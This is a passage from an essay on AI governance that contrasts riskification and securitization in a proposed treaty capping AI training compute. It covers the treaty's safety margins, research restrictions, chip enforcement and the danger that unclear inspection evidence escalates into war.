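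Most of this is riskification. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a safety margin, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing AI. The coalition could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of control and other conditions were met. The argument for the agreement also starts from risk tolerance. Scher and colleagues hold that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far less likely and far less deadly dangers.

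*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes another draft treaty with a similar margin. The treaty would forbid superintelligence. It would also forbid activities that materially advance towards it, "due to the uncertainty" about when further progress would produce superintelligence.

A wide margin can be intrusive even when nobody has named an enemy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in just over two years, and a developer could build it without exceeding the limit. They therefore propose to restrict some AI research too, and to use interviews and intelligence gathering to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They concede that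 governments could abuse these powers, but consider the present course worse because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone would control the system, which they think unlikely on the present course, and this weakens their argument.

Securitization enters mainly through enforcement. Intelligence agencies would help find hidden AI chips, and the coalition would deny chips to countries outside the agreement. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues do not specify these other measures. If they included bombing a data centre in a country that had never joined, members would be breaking a rule that normally protects states from attack, and would have to justify the bombing as defence against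 a named opponent and an urgent threat.

The two logics can be combined, as in this proposal, because a ban can rest on precaution and still require exceptional measures against a state that defies it. But a ban does not necessarily need both. Courts and police could enforce a domestic ban, as they enforce bans on asbestos, and countries that accepted inspection could settle most disputes through agreed procedures.

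The two logics would conflict when the evidence was unclear. Suppose inspectors could not account for 2% of the chips in a Chinese data centre. An official managing a risk would treat this as a failed control, order another inspection and perhaps lower the limit on training until the chips were found. An official who saw a threat might assume the chips were already in a secret laboratory and prepare an attack, which could start a war even if the discrepancy was only a clerical error. An agreement that specified in advance how much evidence each response required would make such a war less likely, although it could not force a frightened government to wait for that evidence.
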